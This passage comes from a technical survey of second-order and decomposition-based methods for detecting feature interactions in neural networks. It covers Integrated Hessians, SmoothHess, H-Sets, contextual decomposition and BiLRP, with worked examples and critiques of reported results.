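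Smooth networks have a different problem, saturation, in which the output is flat around the input. The sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-(x_1+x_2)})$ has a mixed derivative of about $-2\times10^{-9}$ at $(10,10)$, but its mixed difference from $(0,0)$ is about $-0.5$. Raising either feature from 0 to 10 brings the output close to 1, so raising the other as well adds almost nothing.

Janizek and colleagues show the same failure in a network that computes XOR. Its output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on, and low when both are on or both are off. The output is flat around all four possible inputs, so the input Hessian is zero at each of them. This problem also affects methods that average the input Hessian over many inputs, as Cui and colleagues did in 2019 for Bayesian neural networks.

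### Integrated Gradients applied to itself

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, deals with saturation for single features. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

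These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. In the XOR network, they are the same at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, both features score zero at $(0,0)$ because neither differs from its baseline value. At $(1,1)$ the output is the same as at the baseline, so the scores add up to zero, and since the network treats the two features alike, each score is zero.

Janizek and colleagues observed that $\phi_i$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain it too. Their method, Integrated Hessians, defines the interaction of $i$ and $j$ as the part of feature $i$'s score that Integrated Gradients assigns to feature $j$:

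$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j\big(\phi_i(x)\big).$$

To compute this for two different features, we first differentiate $\phi_i$ with respect to $x_j$. Inside the integral, $x_j$ appears only in the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$, whose $j$-th coordinate moves $\alpha$ times as fast as $x_j$. The chain rule therefore adds a factor of $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j}(x) = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

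We then average this derivative along the same line. At a fraction $\beta$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$, the distance $x_i-x_i'$ shrinks to $\beta(x_i-x_i')$, and $\alpha(x-x')$ shrinks to $\alpha\beta(x-x')$. Multiplying by $x_j-x_j'$ gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

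When $i=j$, the factor $x_i-x_i'$ also depends on the variable we differentiate by, so the product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal score $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of feature $i$. The scores in row $i$ add up to $\phi_i$, and the full table adds up to $f(x)-f(x')$, with each pair counted twice, as $\Gamma_{ij}$ and $\Gamma_{ji}$.

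In the XOR network, all the scores at $(0,0)$ are zero. At $(1,1)$ they are:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.48 | −5.48 |
| Feature B | −5.48 | 5.48 |

Each feature raises the output on its own, and the interaction cancels the increase. The four scores add up to zero, as they should.

A formula for XOR gives the same pattern. On binary inputs, XOR equals $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, whose mixed derivative is $-2$ everywhere. Since $\alpha\beta$ averages $1/4$, the off-diagonal score at $(1,1)$ is $-0.5$. The diagonal score is $0.5$, the average of the first derivative $1-2\alpha\beta$ along the line. The two off-diagonal scores add up to $-1$, half the mixed difference of $-2$, because Integrated Hessians assigns the other half of a product to main effects.

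Averaging along the line also helps with the saturated sigmoid. The off-diagonal score at $(10,10)$ is about $-0.27$ because the line from $(0,0)$ passes through the region where the slope changes.

But the line covers only a small part of the rectangle. In the XOR example, it never comes near $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, where the output is high. Two networks that agree near the line but differ at those corners would receive the same scores, even though their mixed differences are unequal.

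### Sampling and the choice of baseline

Neither integral has a simple formula for most networks, so Janizek and colleagues replace them with a sum over a grid of $k\times m$ points:

$$\hat\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \frac{(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')}{km}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m} \frac{\ell}{k}\,\frac{p}{m}\; \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\frac{\ell}{k}\frac{p}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Fewer than 300 points were generally enough for the scores to add up to approximately the output difference, and often about 50 were enough. Larger models and inputs with more features required more points.

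The sum takes each sample at the far end of its interval, which can introduce a noticeable error. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, a grid of $17\times17=289$ points gives an off-diagonal score of 0.280 instead of 0.25. Sampling at the midpoint of each interval gives exactly 0.25 for any grid size.

When no single baseline is natural, Expected Hessians averages over baselines drawn from a data distribution $D$. It also draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at random between 0 and 1:

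$$\Gamma^{\text{EG}}_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\beta,\;x'\sim D}\left[(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\,\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right].$$

In a simulation by Janizek and colleagues, averaging over baselines drawn from the training data identified interactions better than using either of two single baselines, but averaging can still miss interactions. For $x_1x_2$ with independent features, the averaged score is $(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)/4$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the features' means. The score is zero whenever either feature equals its mean, because the contributions from baselines above and below that mean cancel out.

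### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

Integrating along a line does not help with ReLU networks, because an integral of zeros is still zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, without training the network again:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right).$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the integration variable. Janizek and colleagues print the exponent with a minus sign, but that would approximate $\max(0,-z)$.

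SoftPlus turns the jump in ReLU's slope into a gradual rise. Its second derivative is a bump of height $\beta/4$ around $z=0$, and the area under the bump is always 1 because the slope still rises from 0 to 1. For $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ with baseline $(-1,-1)$ and input $(1,1)$, the off-diagonal score of Integrated Hessians is 0 without smoothing and about $0.347$ with a large $\beta$.

A larger $\beta$ makes SoftPlus follow ReLU more closely, but it also narrows the bump in the second derivative, making it easier to miss with a fixed number of samples. For a single SoftPlus unit with $d$ inputs, Janizek and colleagues derive a bound on the number of points needed that is proportional to $d\beta^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. In untrained networks with five and ten hidden layers and 100 input features, they needed fewer points for the scores to add up to the right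 total as they lowered $\beta$ from 20 to 1.

Neural Interaction Detection falsely detects an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\text{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$, which equals $x_1+x_2$. The mixed derivative avoids this error when SoftPlus replaces ReLU. Since $\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z)-\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(-z)=z$ exactly, the smoothed function is still $x_1+x_2$, and its mixed derivative is zero.

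Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus can give different scores to ReLU networks that compute the same function. For example, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ and $\frac12\text{ReLU}(2z)$ are identical, but smoothing turns the first into $\text{SoftPlus}_{\beta}(z)$ and the second into $\text{SoftPlus}_{2\beta}(z)$, whose second derivative at $z=0$ is twice as large. Integrated Hessians is implementation invariant for networks that are already smooth, but not for ReLU networks that first need smoothing.

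### Interactions between words

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Janizek and colleagues compute Integrated Hessians for the numbers in the embeddings, then add up the scores for each pair of words. Their baseline is an embedding of all zeros, which normally represents padding. DistilBERT does not need SoftPlus because its activation function, GELU, is already smooth.

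DistilBERT captured the negation in "this movie was not bad", which the convolutional network missed. On the validation data, DistilBERT was 91% accurate and the convolutional network was 82% accurate. Negation may account for part of this gap, but a few example sentences are not enough to estimate how much.

DistilBERT also has positive interactions between words with similar meanings, such as the negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". It classifies this phrase as negative with 99.84% confidence, compared with 99.81% for "a bad movie", so the extra adjectives barely change the prediction.

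Integrated Hessians scores only pairs, so the effect of any larger interaction ends up in the scores for pairs and main effects. Janizek and colleagues found some interactions between words hard to interpret, and suggest unmodelled higher-order interactions as one possible reason. In principle, applying Integrated Gradients to itself more times would give scores for larger sets of features.

### Mutating one feature and re-scoring the others

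Another way to avoid vanishing second derivatives is to compare first-order scores at two inputs. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, did this with Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM). They studied networks that predict, among other things, where transcription factors bind to DNA. These proteins recognise short sequence patterns called motifs.

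DFIM first computes an attribution $C_t$ for every position $t$ in a sequence $X$. It then mutates one position $s$ to get a new sequence $X'$ and computes the attributions again. The interaction score of $t$ with $s$ is the change:

$$\text{FIS}(t \mid s) = C_t(X) - C_t(X').$$

If $C_t$ were the drop in output from removing feature $t$, this score would be the mixed difference. Greenside and colleagues instead use either the gradient times the input or DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Both methods compute the attributions for all positions in one backward pass.

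The score can depend on which feature we mutate. Suppose the function is $\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1.5)$ and a mutation sets a feature to 0. At $(1,1)$, the gradient times the input is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

| Mutated feature | Other feature's attribution before | After | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mixed difference is 1 in both directions. Mutating $x_1$ moves the input across the kink, where the slopes change, but mutating $x_2$ doesn't.

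The main advantage of DFIM is that it takes less computation than mutating every pair of features. One backward pass for each mutation gives the mutated feature's interactions with all the others, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of features, while the number of evaluations needed to mutate every pair grows quadratically. Janizek and colleagues point out that the method suits inputs with only a few possible values, such as the four letters of DNA.

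Greenside and colleagues first tested DFIM on 60,000 simulated sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained motifs for both ELF1 and SIX5, two transcription factors. They also inserted motifs for two other factors at random. The network classified the validation sequences perfectly, and only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 motifs had high interaction scores. The test is fairly easy because its one true interaction determines the class.

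In a network trained on real binding data, motifs for the factors GATA1 and TAL1 interacted more strongly when they were less than 20 letters apart. Some interactions extended to about 70 letters, which agrees with earlier laboratory evidence that mutations in GATA1 motifs can affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away.

### Smoothing the whole function

SoftPlus smooths each unit separately, which makes the overall effect on the network's function hard to control. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, instead smooth the function itself by averaging its output over random perturbations of the input:

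$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

Here $\delta$ is normally distributed noise with covariance $\Sigma$, often $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix. SmoothHess is the Hessian of $h$. We cannot estimate it by averaging the Hessians of $f$ at the perturbed inputs, because for a ReLU network they are all zero. Torop and colleagues instead extend Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions, to write the Hessian in terms of gradients:

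$$\nabla^2 h(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Sigma^{-1}\delta\,\nabla f(x+\delta)^\top\right].$$

The entry for $i$ and $j$ depends on whether the slope in $x_j$ tends to be higher when the noise increases $x_i$. For a single ReLU at $z=0$, the slope is 1 when the noise is positive and 0 when it is negative. The formula gives $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, even though the ReLU's second derivative is zero at every sampled point.

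To estimate SmoothHess, we draw $n$ perturbations $\delta$ and compute the gradient at each perturbed input. For each perturbation, we multiply every entry of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by every entry of the gradient to get a matrix, then average the $n$ matrices. The estimate may not be quite symmetric with a finite sample, so Torop and colleagues average it with its transpose.

For a fixed $\sigma$, SmoothHess depends only on the function, so two ReLU networks that compute the same function get the same result. For $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the mixed entry falls from 0.104 with $\sigma=1$ to 0.010 with $\sigma=0.5$, because less of the noise reaches the kink. SmoothHess can miss an interaction if the input lies deep inside a linear region, since it does not follow a path back to a baseline.

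Torop and colleagues compared SmoothHess with the SoftPlus Hessian on a network trained to fit $Kx_1x_2$, where $K$ is 5, 3, 12 or $-10$ depending on the quadrant. The origin is equally close to all four quadrants, so a symmetric average of their mixed derivatives there is 2.5. SmoothHess was close to 2.5 except at very small $\sigma$, where it reflected noise in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian reached 2.5 only in a narrow range of $\beta$.

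They also tested how well gradients and Hessians predict a network's behaviour near an input. They used each method's scores to build a quadratic approximation and measured its squared error within a given radius of the input. The table shows the errors for the predicted class's score on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, gradient and Hessian | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |
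| SoftPlus, gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian smoothing, gradient only | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |

Gaussian smoothing with the Hessian had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius, though the margins were smaller on MNIST. Torop and colleagues tried only three values of $\sigma$ for this method but over a hundred values of $\beta$ for SoftPlus. A low error shows that the Hessian describes the network well near the input, but the CIFAR10 and MNIST networks had no known interactions to check it against.

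The full Hessian has $d^2$ entries for $d$ features, so memory and computation per sample grow quadratically. An ImageNet photograph gives roughly $10^{10}$ entries, according to Torop and colleagues. They suggest estimating only the strongest patterns in the Hessian, but leave this to future work.

### From pairs of pixels to sets

*H-Sets* avoids computing a full Hessian for an image by starting from a few important pixels. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region becomes a seed. The method then computes the second derivatives of the class score that involve the seed, and adds to the seed's set any pixel whose mixed derivative with the seed exceeds 0.5. It repeats the search from the new pixels until the set reaches 2,000 features for ImageNet or 3,000 for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs.

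This procedure does not establish that the whole set interacts, because interacting pairs do not guarantee a higher-order interaction. The search does not check every pair, since it can link two pixels through a third. It also excludes pairs with strongly negative derivatives, such as the two inputs of $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, because the threshold applies to the signed value.

Second derivatives can also vanish in flat, saturated regions. *H-Sets* uses the Hessian only for detection because this makes second derivatives unreliable as importance scores. But detection is affected too, since a pair whose second derivative vanishes fails the detection threshold.

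### What the H-Sets score measures

Once it has a set $I$, the method scores it with gradients. For a subset $T$ of $I$, let $a_T$ equal $x-x'$ for the features in $T$ and zero for the rest. The score of $T$ is the average size of the slope in that direction along the line from the baseline to the input:

$$g(T) = \int_0^1 \left|\nabla f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot \frac{a_T}{\|a_T\|}\right| d\alpha.$$

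The final score of $I$ is the sum of $g(T)$ over randomly sampled subsets $T$ of $I$. *H-Sets* describes this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, or pure interaction. But a pure interaction subtracts the effects of smaller subsets, and this sum only adds non-negative terms.

The function $x_1+x_2$ shows the difference. At $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the subsets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ each contribute 1, and $\{1,2\}$ contributes $\sqrt2$. Counting each subset once gives a score of about 3.41, although the pure interaction is zero. The score is closer to a group total because it includes main effects, but it still exceeds the actual group total of 2.

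The scores can also add up to more than the output difference, so they lack the completeness that *H-Sets* claims for them. For $x_1-x_2$ at the same input and baseline, the output difference is zero, but $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ each contribute 1.

The printed smoothing formula has an error too. *H-Sets* says that it replaces $\max(0,z)$ with

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1+\dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z<0,\\[2mm] \dfrac{z}{\sqrt{z^2+\tau}} & z\ge 0,\end{cases}$$

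where $\tau$ is a small positive constant. For large positive $z$ this is close to 1, not to $z$, so it cannot stand in for ReLU. The formula comes from *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018), a paper on attacks against explanation methods, which uses it to smooth the gradient of ReLU.

Even when treated as a gradient, $h$ jumps from 1 down to 0 at $z=0$. Apart from this jump, it rises by 1 on each side of zero, 2 in total, whereas the slope of ReLU rises by 1. The smooth function $\frac12\left(z+\sqrt{z^2+\tau}\right)$ does approximate ReLU.

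### Results on ImageNet and CUB

*H-Sets* compares the method with Archipelago and with MoXI, which builds a set of image patches by repeatedly adding the patch that most increases the model's confidence. The main test, ROAD, removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and gives a higher score the more the output for the predicted class falls. The table also includes Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which score features individually.

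| Dataset | Network | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| CUB | VGG | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| CUB | ResNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
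| CUB | DenseNet | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| CUB | MobileNet | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

H-Sets scores higher than Archipelago and MoXI in every row. However, DeepLIFT, which does not detect interactions, scores higher than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks. ROAD measures whether an explanation ranks important pixels highly, so a good score does not show that the pixels interact.

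The H-Sets explanations are also concentrated on few pixels. Their Gini index, which is 1 when a single pixel has all the importance, ranges from 0.89 to 0.98. MoXI has a higher index for MobileNet on ImageNet and for DenseNet on CUB. The H-Sets index depends partly on the limit on set size. For MobileNet on ImageNet, raising the limit from 250 to 5,000 features lowered the index from 0.99 to 0.85.

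Other tests suggest that the choice of seeds matters more than the Hessian threshold. With MobileNet on ImageNet, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 gave ROAD scores between 0.37 and 0.41. Choosing seeds at random instead of with Integrated Gradients lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.32 for MobileNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG on CUB. Some of the method's success therefore comes from first-order scores.

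The method is also slow. On ImageNet it took 16 to 46 seconds per image, depending on the network, compared with 8 to 14 for Archipelago and 10 to 21 for MoXI. Integrated Gradients took at most a quarter of a second.

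## Interactions read by splitting the signal inside the network

Another way to find interactions is to run the network on one input and track which features each part of the signal comes from. Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced in *Beyond Word Importance*, does this for LSTMs.

### "Not good" in one unit

Write a unit's activation as $p+r$, where $p$ is the part due to a chosen phrase and $r$ is the remainder. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns these into $Wp$ and $Wr$, so the split stays exact. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ is harder, because $\sigma(p+r)$ is usually not $\sigma(p)+\sigma(r)$. The method adds the two parts in both possible orders and averages the phrase's effect. With a bias $b$, the new phrase part is

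$$p' = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+b)-\sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(p+r+b)-\sigma(r+b)\big].$$

The remainder gets the same formula with $p$ and $r$ swapped, and the bias keeps $\sigma(b)$. The three shares add up to the activation.

LSTMs also multiply a candidate value by a gate between 0 and 1, which controls how much of that value enters the network's memory. If both factors are sums of labelled parts, their product expands into one term for each pair of parts. Terms that combine the phrase's parts with each other or with the biases count toward the phrase. All other terms, including those that mix the phrase with other words, go to the remainder.

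Take "the film is not good" and a unit that registers praise, with these invented numbers. "Good" supplies the whole candidate value, 0.5. The gate's input is $-3$ from "not" and $1$ from "the film is", with a bias of 0, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The share of "not" in the gate is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(-3)-\sigma(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[\sigma(-2)-\sigma(1)\big] = -0.53.$$

| Part of the gate | Value | Times the candidate value | Goes to |
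|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.50 | 0.25 | "not good" |
| "not" | −0.53 | −0.27 | "not good" |
| "the film is" | 0.15 | 0.08 | remainder |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.06 | |

The phrase "not good" scores $0.25-0.27=-0.02$. To get the interaction, we score each word as a phrase of its own and subtract. "Good" scores 0.25, because the product of "not" and "good" now belongs to the remainder, and "not" scores 0. The interaction is

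$$-0.02-0.25-0=-0.27.$$

This agrees with the mixed difference. With absent words set to zero, the mixed difference of "not" and "good" is $-0.23$ without "the film is" and $-0.31$ with it, and the mean is $-0.27$. The agreement also shows that the method has a baseline of zeros, even though the user never chooses one, because it counts a word outside the phrase as absent when the word's signal is zero.

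Murdoch and colleagues applied the same subtraction to negations in film reviews, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". The scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. Interaction scores computed by leaving words out of the input overlapped noticeably around zero for the two groups.

Assigning the mixed products to the remainder is a convention, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies this convention as a source of error in the method.

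### Interactions that the rule misses

The example works because the unit multiplies two signals. When two features meet only inside a nonlinear function, the averaging rule can miss their interaction completely. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ computes AND for binary inputs, and its mixed difference at $(1,1)$ is 1. The rule gives each feature

$$\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0.5$$

and the pair 1, so the interaction score is zero. This happens for any two features that share a unit with nothing but a bias, because their separate shares always add up to the share of the pair.

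If other features also enter the unit, the score is half the mixed difference without them minus half the mixed difference with them. The score can even have the wrong sign. Suppose two words contribute 2 and 1 to a ReLU unit and the rest of the sentence contributes $-2$. The words' mixed difference is 0 without the rest and 1 with it, but their interaction score is $-0.5$. Contextual decomposition therefore depends on an LSTM's gates to reveal interactions and does not transfer automatically to networks without gates.

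### Convolutional networks and hierarchies

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to convolutional networks. Their first version kept the original rules, but it performed poorly on deep ImageNet networks, so they changed two of them. For ReLU, the group's part is now computed as if it were alone:

$$p'=\text{ReLU}(p), \qquad r'=\text{ReLU}(p+r)-\text{ReLU}(p).$$

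Each layer now divides the bias between the two parts in proportion to $|Wp|$ and $|Wr|$, instead of keeping it separate. For max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several activations, the method finds the activation that is largest in the full signal and keeps both of its parts.

Without biases or max-pooling, the new rules have a simple meaning. The group's part at the output is what the network would compute with every other input set to zero. Subtracting the scores of two features from the score of the pair then gives their mixed difference exactly, but so would running the network on the altered inputs, at a similar cost. With biases, the results can differ:

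| Unit and input | Mixed difference | Original rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ at $(2,-1)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The changed rules miss AND because each feature takes half of the bias, leaving 0.5 for each feature and 1 for the pair.

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), introduced by Singh and colleagues, uses these scores to build a hierarchy of feature groups. It starts with single features, selects the highest-scoring ones and tries adding each neighbouring word or pixel. It then ranks the enlarged groups by how much the addition changed the score. This change includes the main effect of the added feature. For example, in the function $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,5)$, adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ changes the score by 5 although the two features don't interact.

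The hierarchy can still show where a prediction goes wrong. For one film review, an LSTM scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. Both scores are reasonable, but the network wrongly predicted a positive review when it combined the phrases. For a photograph that an image network labelled "puck", the hierarchy showed that both the puck and the hockey player's skates contributed to the label.

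The rules accept any set of features, but the search covers only contiguous groups. If "not" and "good" are several words apart, any group that contains both must also contain the words between them, so its score includes the effects of those words.

### Sampling the context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that a phrase's score in both versions depends on the sentence around it. In the original version, $r$ appears in the formula for $p'$. In ACD, the remainder affects the phrase's share of the bias. The score of "good" may therefore already reflect the presence of "not", which makes it a poor baseline for measuring what the two words contribute jointly.

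Their correction, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), replaces the words around the phrase with alternatives drawn from a language model. At each nonlinear function, it averages the effect of removing the phrase's part from the total signal $h$:

$$p'=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(h)-\sigma(h-p)\big].$$

In the main experiments, the method drew 20 samples for the ten words nearest to the phrase. Jin and colleagues also introduced Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which needs no rules for the layers. SOC samples the context in the same way but replaces the phrase with padding and compares the network's outputs.

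The table gives the correlation between phrase scores and human ratings of the same phrases from film reviews. It also includes GradSHAP, a gradient method that scores words one at a time, and the simple approach of giving the network only the phrase.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |
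| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phrase on its own | 0.49 | 0.56 |

Sampling helps considerably, especially on BERT. But SOC does about as well as SCD or better without using the network's internals. GradSHAP also matches SCD on BERT even though it cannot represent interactions, so human ratings of phrases are a weak test of whether a method finds interactions.

Sampling also makes the interaction score depend on the language model. Suppose the network computes an AND of two words that are both present, and when one word is scored, the samples include the other with probability $q$. Each word then scores $q$ and the pair scores 1, so the interaction is $1-2q$. As $q$ rises from 0 to 1, the interaction falls from 1 to $-1$, although the network's function stays the same.

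Transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, require further choices about what to split. Jin and colleagues do not split the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. For short phrases, they also leave the scaling factor in layer normalisation whole, assuming the phrase has little effect on it.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapts the approach to trace contributions between a transformer's internal components and so find circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour. On three standard tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name, its circuits matched the full model's performance with fewer components than rival methods needed. They were also 80% more faithful to the model than random circuits of up to 60% of the model's size. These results are good evidence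 that the method finds important components, but the experiments did not test interactions between words.

### Why similarity scores break down into pairs

Some networks measure how similar two inputs are. They turn each input into an embedding and take the dot product of the two embeddings, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) explains these similarity scores with pairs of features, one from each input.

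Pairs are the natural unit because every term in a dot product needs something from both sides. If either embedding is zero, the similarity is zero, so neither input has a main effect relative to a zero embedding. For a linear embedding $\phi(x)=Wx$, the score splits exactly:

$$\langle Wx, Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_{:,i},W_{:,i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'},$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the column of weights for feature $i$. Take $\phi(x)=(x_1+x_2,\;x_2)$ with inputs $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. Their embeddings are $(3,2)$ and $(3,1)$, so the similarity is $9+2=11$. The pairs contribute:

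| | $x'_1=2$ | $x'_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2=2$ | 4 | 4 |

For deeper networks, Eberle and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with an output and passes it back through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ its weight into unit $k$, the rule is

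$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,\rho(w_{j'k})}\,R_k, \qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to positive contributions. The new method, BiLRP, passes relevance back from pairs of units to pairs of units. It does not need to store every pair, because the same result comes from running ordinary LRP on each embedding dimension $m$ of both inputs, then combining the results at the end:

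$$R_{ii'}=\sum_m R_{im}\,R_{i'm}.$$

An embedding with $h$ dimensions therefore needs $2h$ runs. For the image network VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues first reduced the embedding to 100 dimensions with a random projection.

With $\gamma=0$, BiLRP gives the mixed second derivative times the two feature values. For ReLU networks without biases, Integrated Hessians with a zero baseline gives the same result up to a constant factor. The derivative is taken across the two inputs, so it is a sum of products of first derivatives and does not vanish, whereas in an ordinary ReLU classifier it does.

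To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. The correct explanation links each digit to its match. BiLRP with $\gamma=0.09$ came closest to this explanation, while $\gamma=0$ added some spurious negative links. Finding the best $\gamma$ this way required knowing the correct explanation, which is unavailable for most networks.

In BiLRP's analysis of photographs, the similarity of two faces in VGG-16's last feature layer depended mostly on the eyes or nose, while in layer 17 it depended on more of the face. This suggested a problem with the last layer. A separate test confirmed it, as classifiers trained on the last layer identified faces in one dataset with 19% accuracy, compared with 62% for layer 17.

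The pairs do not show interactions between features of the same input. Eberle and colleagues also built a network that compares old astronomical tables. It detects adjacent digits by taking the minimum of two digit detectors. A simple version has similarity $\min(x_1,x_2)\cdot\min(x'_1,x'_2)$. When both inputs are $(1,2)$, the rule assigns the whole similarity score to the pair $x_1,x'_1$, but setting any of the four features to zero would remove the similarity, so the interaction has order four.

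The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text encoders. It also describes integrated Jacobians, which replace the layer rules with derivatives averaged over points between a reference input and the actual one. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derives pair scores for image-text encoders such as CLIP, requiring only that the network be differentiable. The paper reports that CLIP matches parts of captions to regions of images, but that this ability varies heavily between kinds of object and changes markedly outside the training domain.

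### Walks through a graph

Graph neural networks take as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node combines signals from its neighbours. The same edges therefore act on the signal in every layer, and their effects multiply.

Suppose node A connects to B and B to C, with edge weights $\lambda_{AB}$ and $\lambda_{BC}$. In a two-layer network that only adds incoming signals, A's starting value $h_A$ reaches C as $\lambda_{AB}\lambda_{BC}h_A$, so removing either edge stops it. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores walks, sequences of connected nodes with one step per layer. Its method, GNN-LRP, applies LRP repeatedly, assigning the output to a node in the top layer, passing that node's relevance to one of its neighbours in the layer below,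 and continuing down to the first layer.

The interaction here is between edges. The sum in the example is additive in the nodes' starting values, so a high score for the walk A–B–C does not mean that the features of A, B and C interact. The walk does show which layer used each edge, which a plain set of edges would not.

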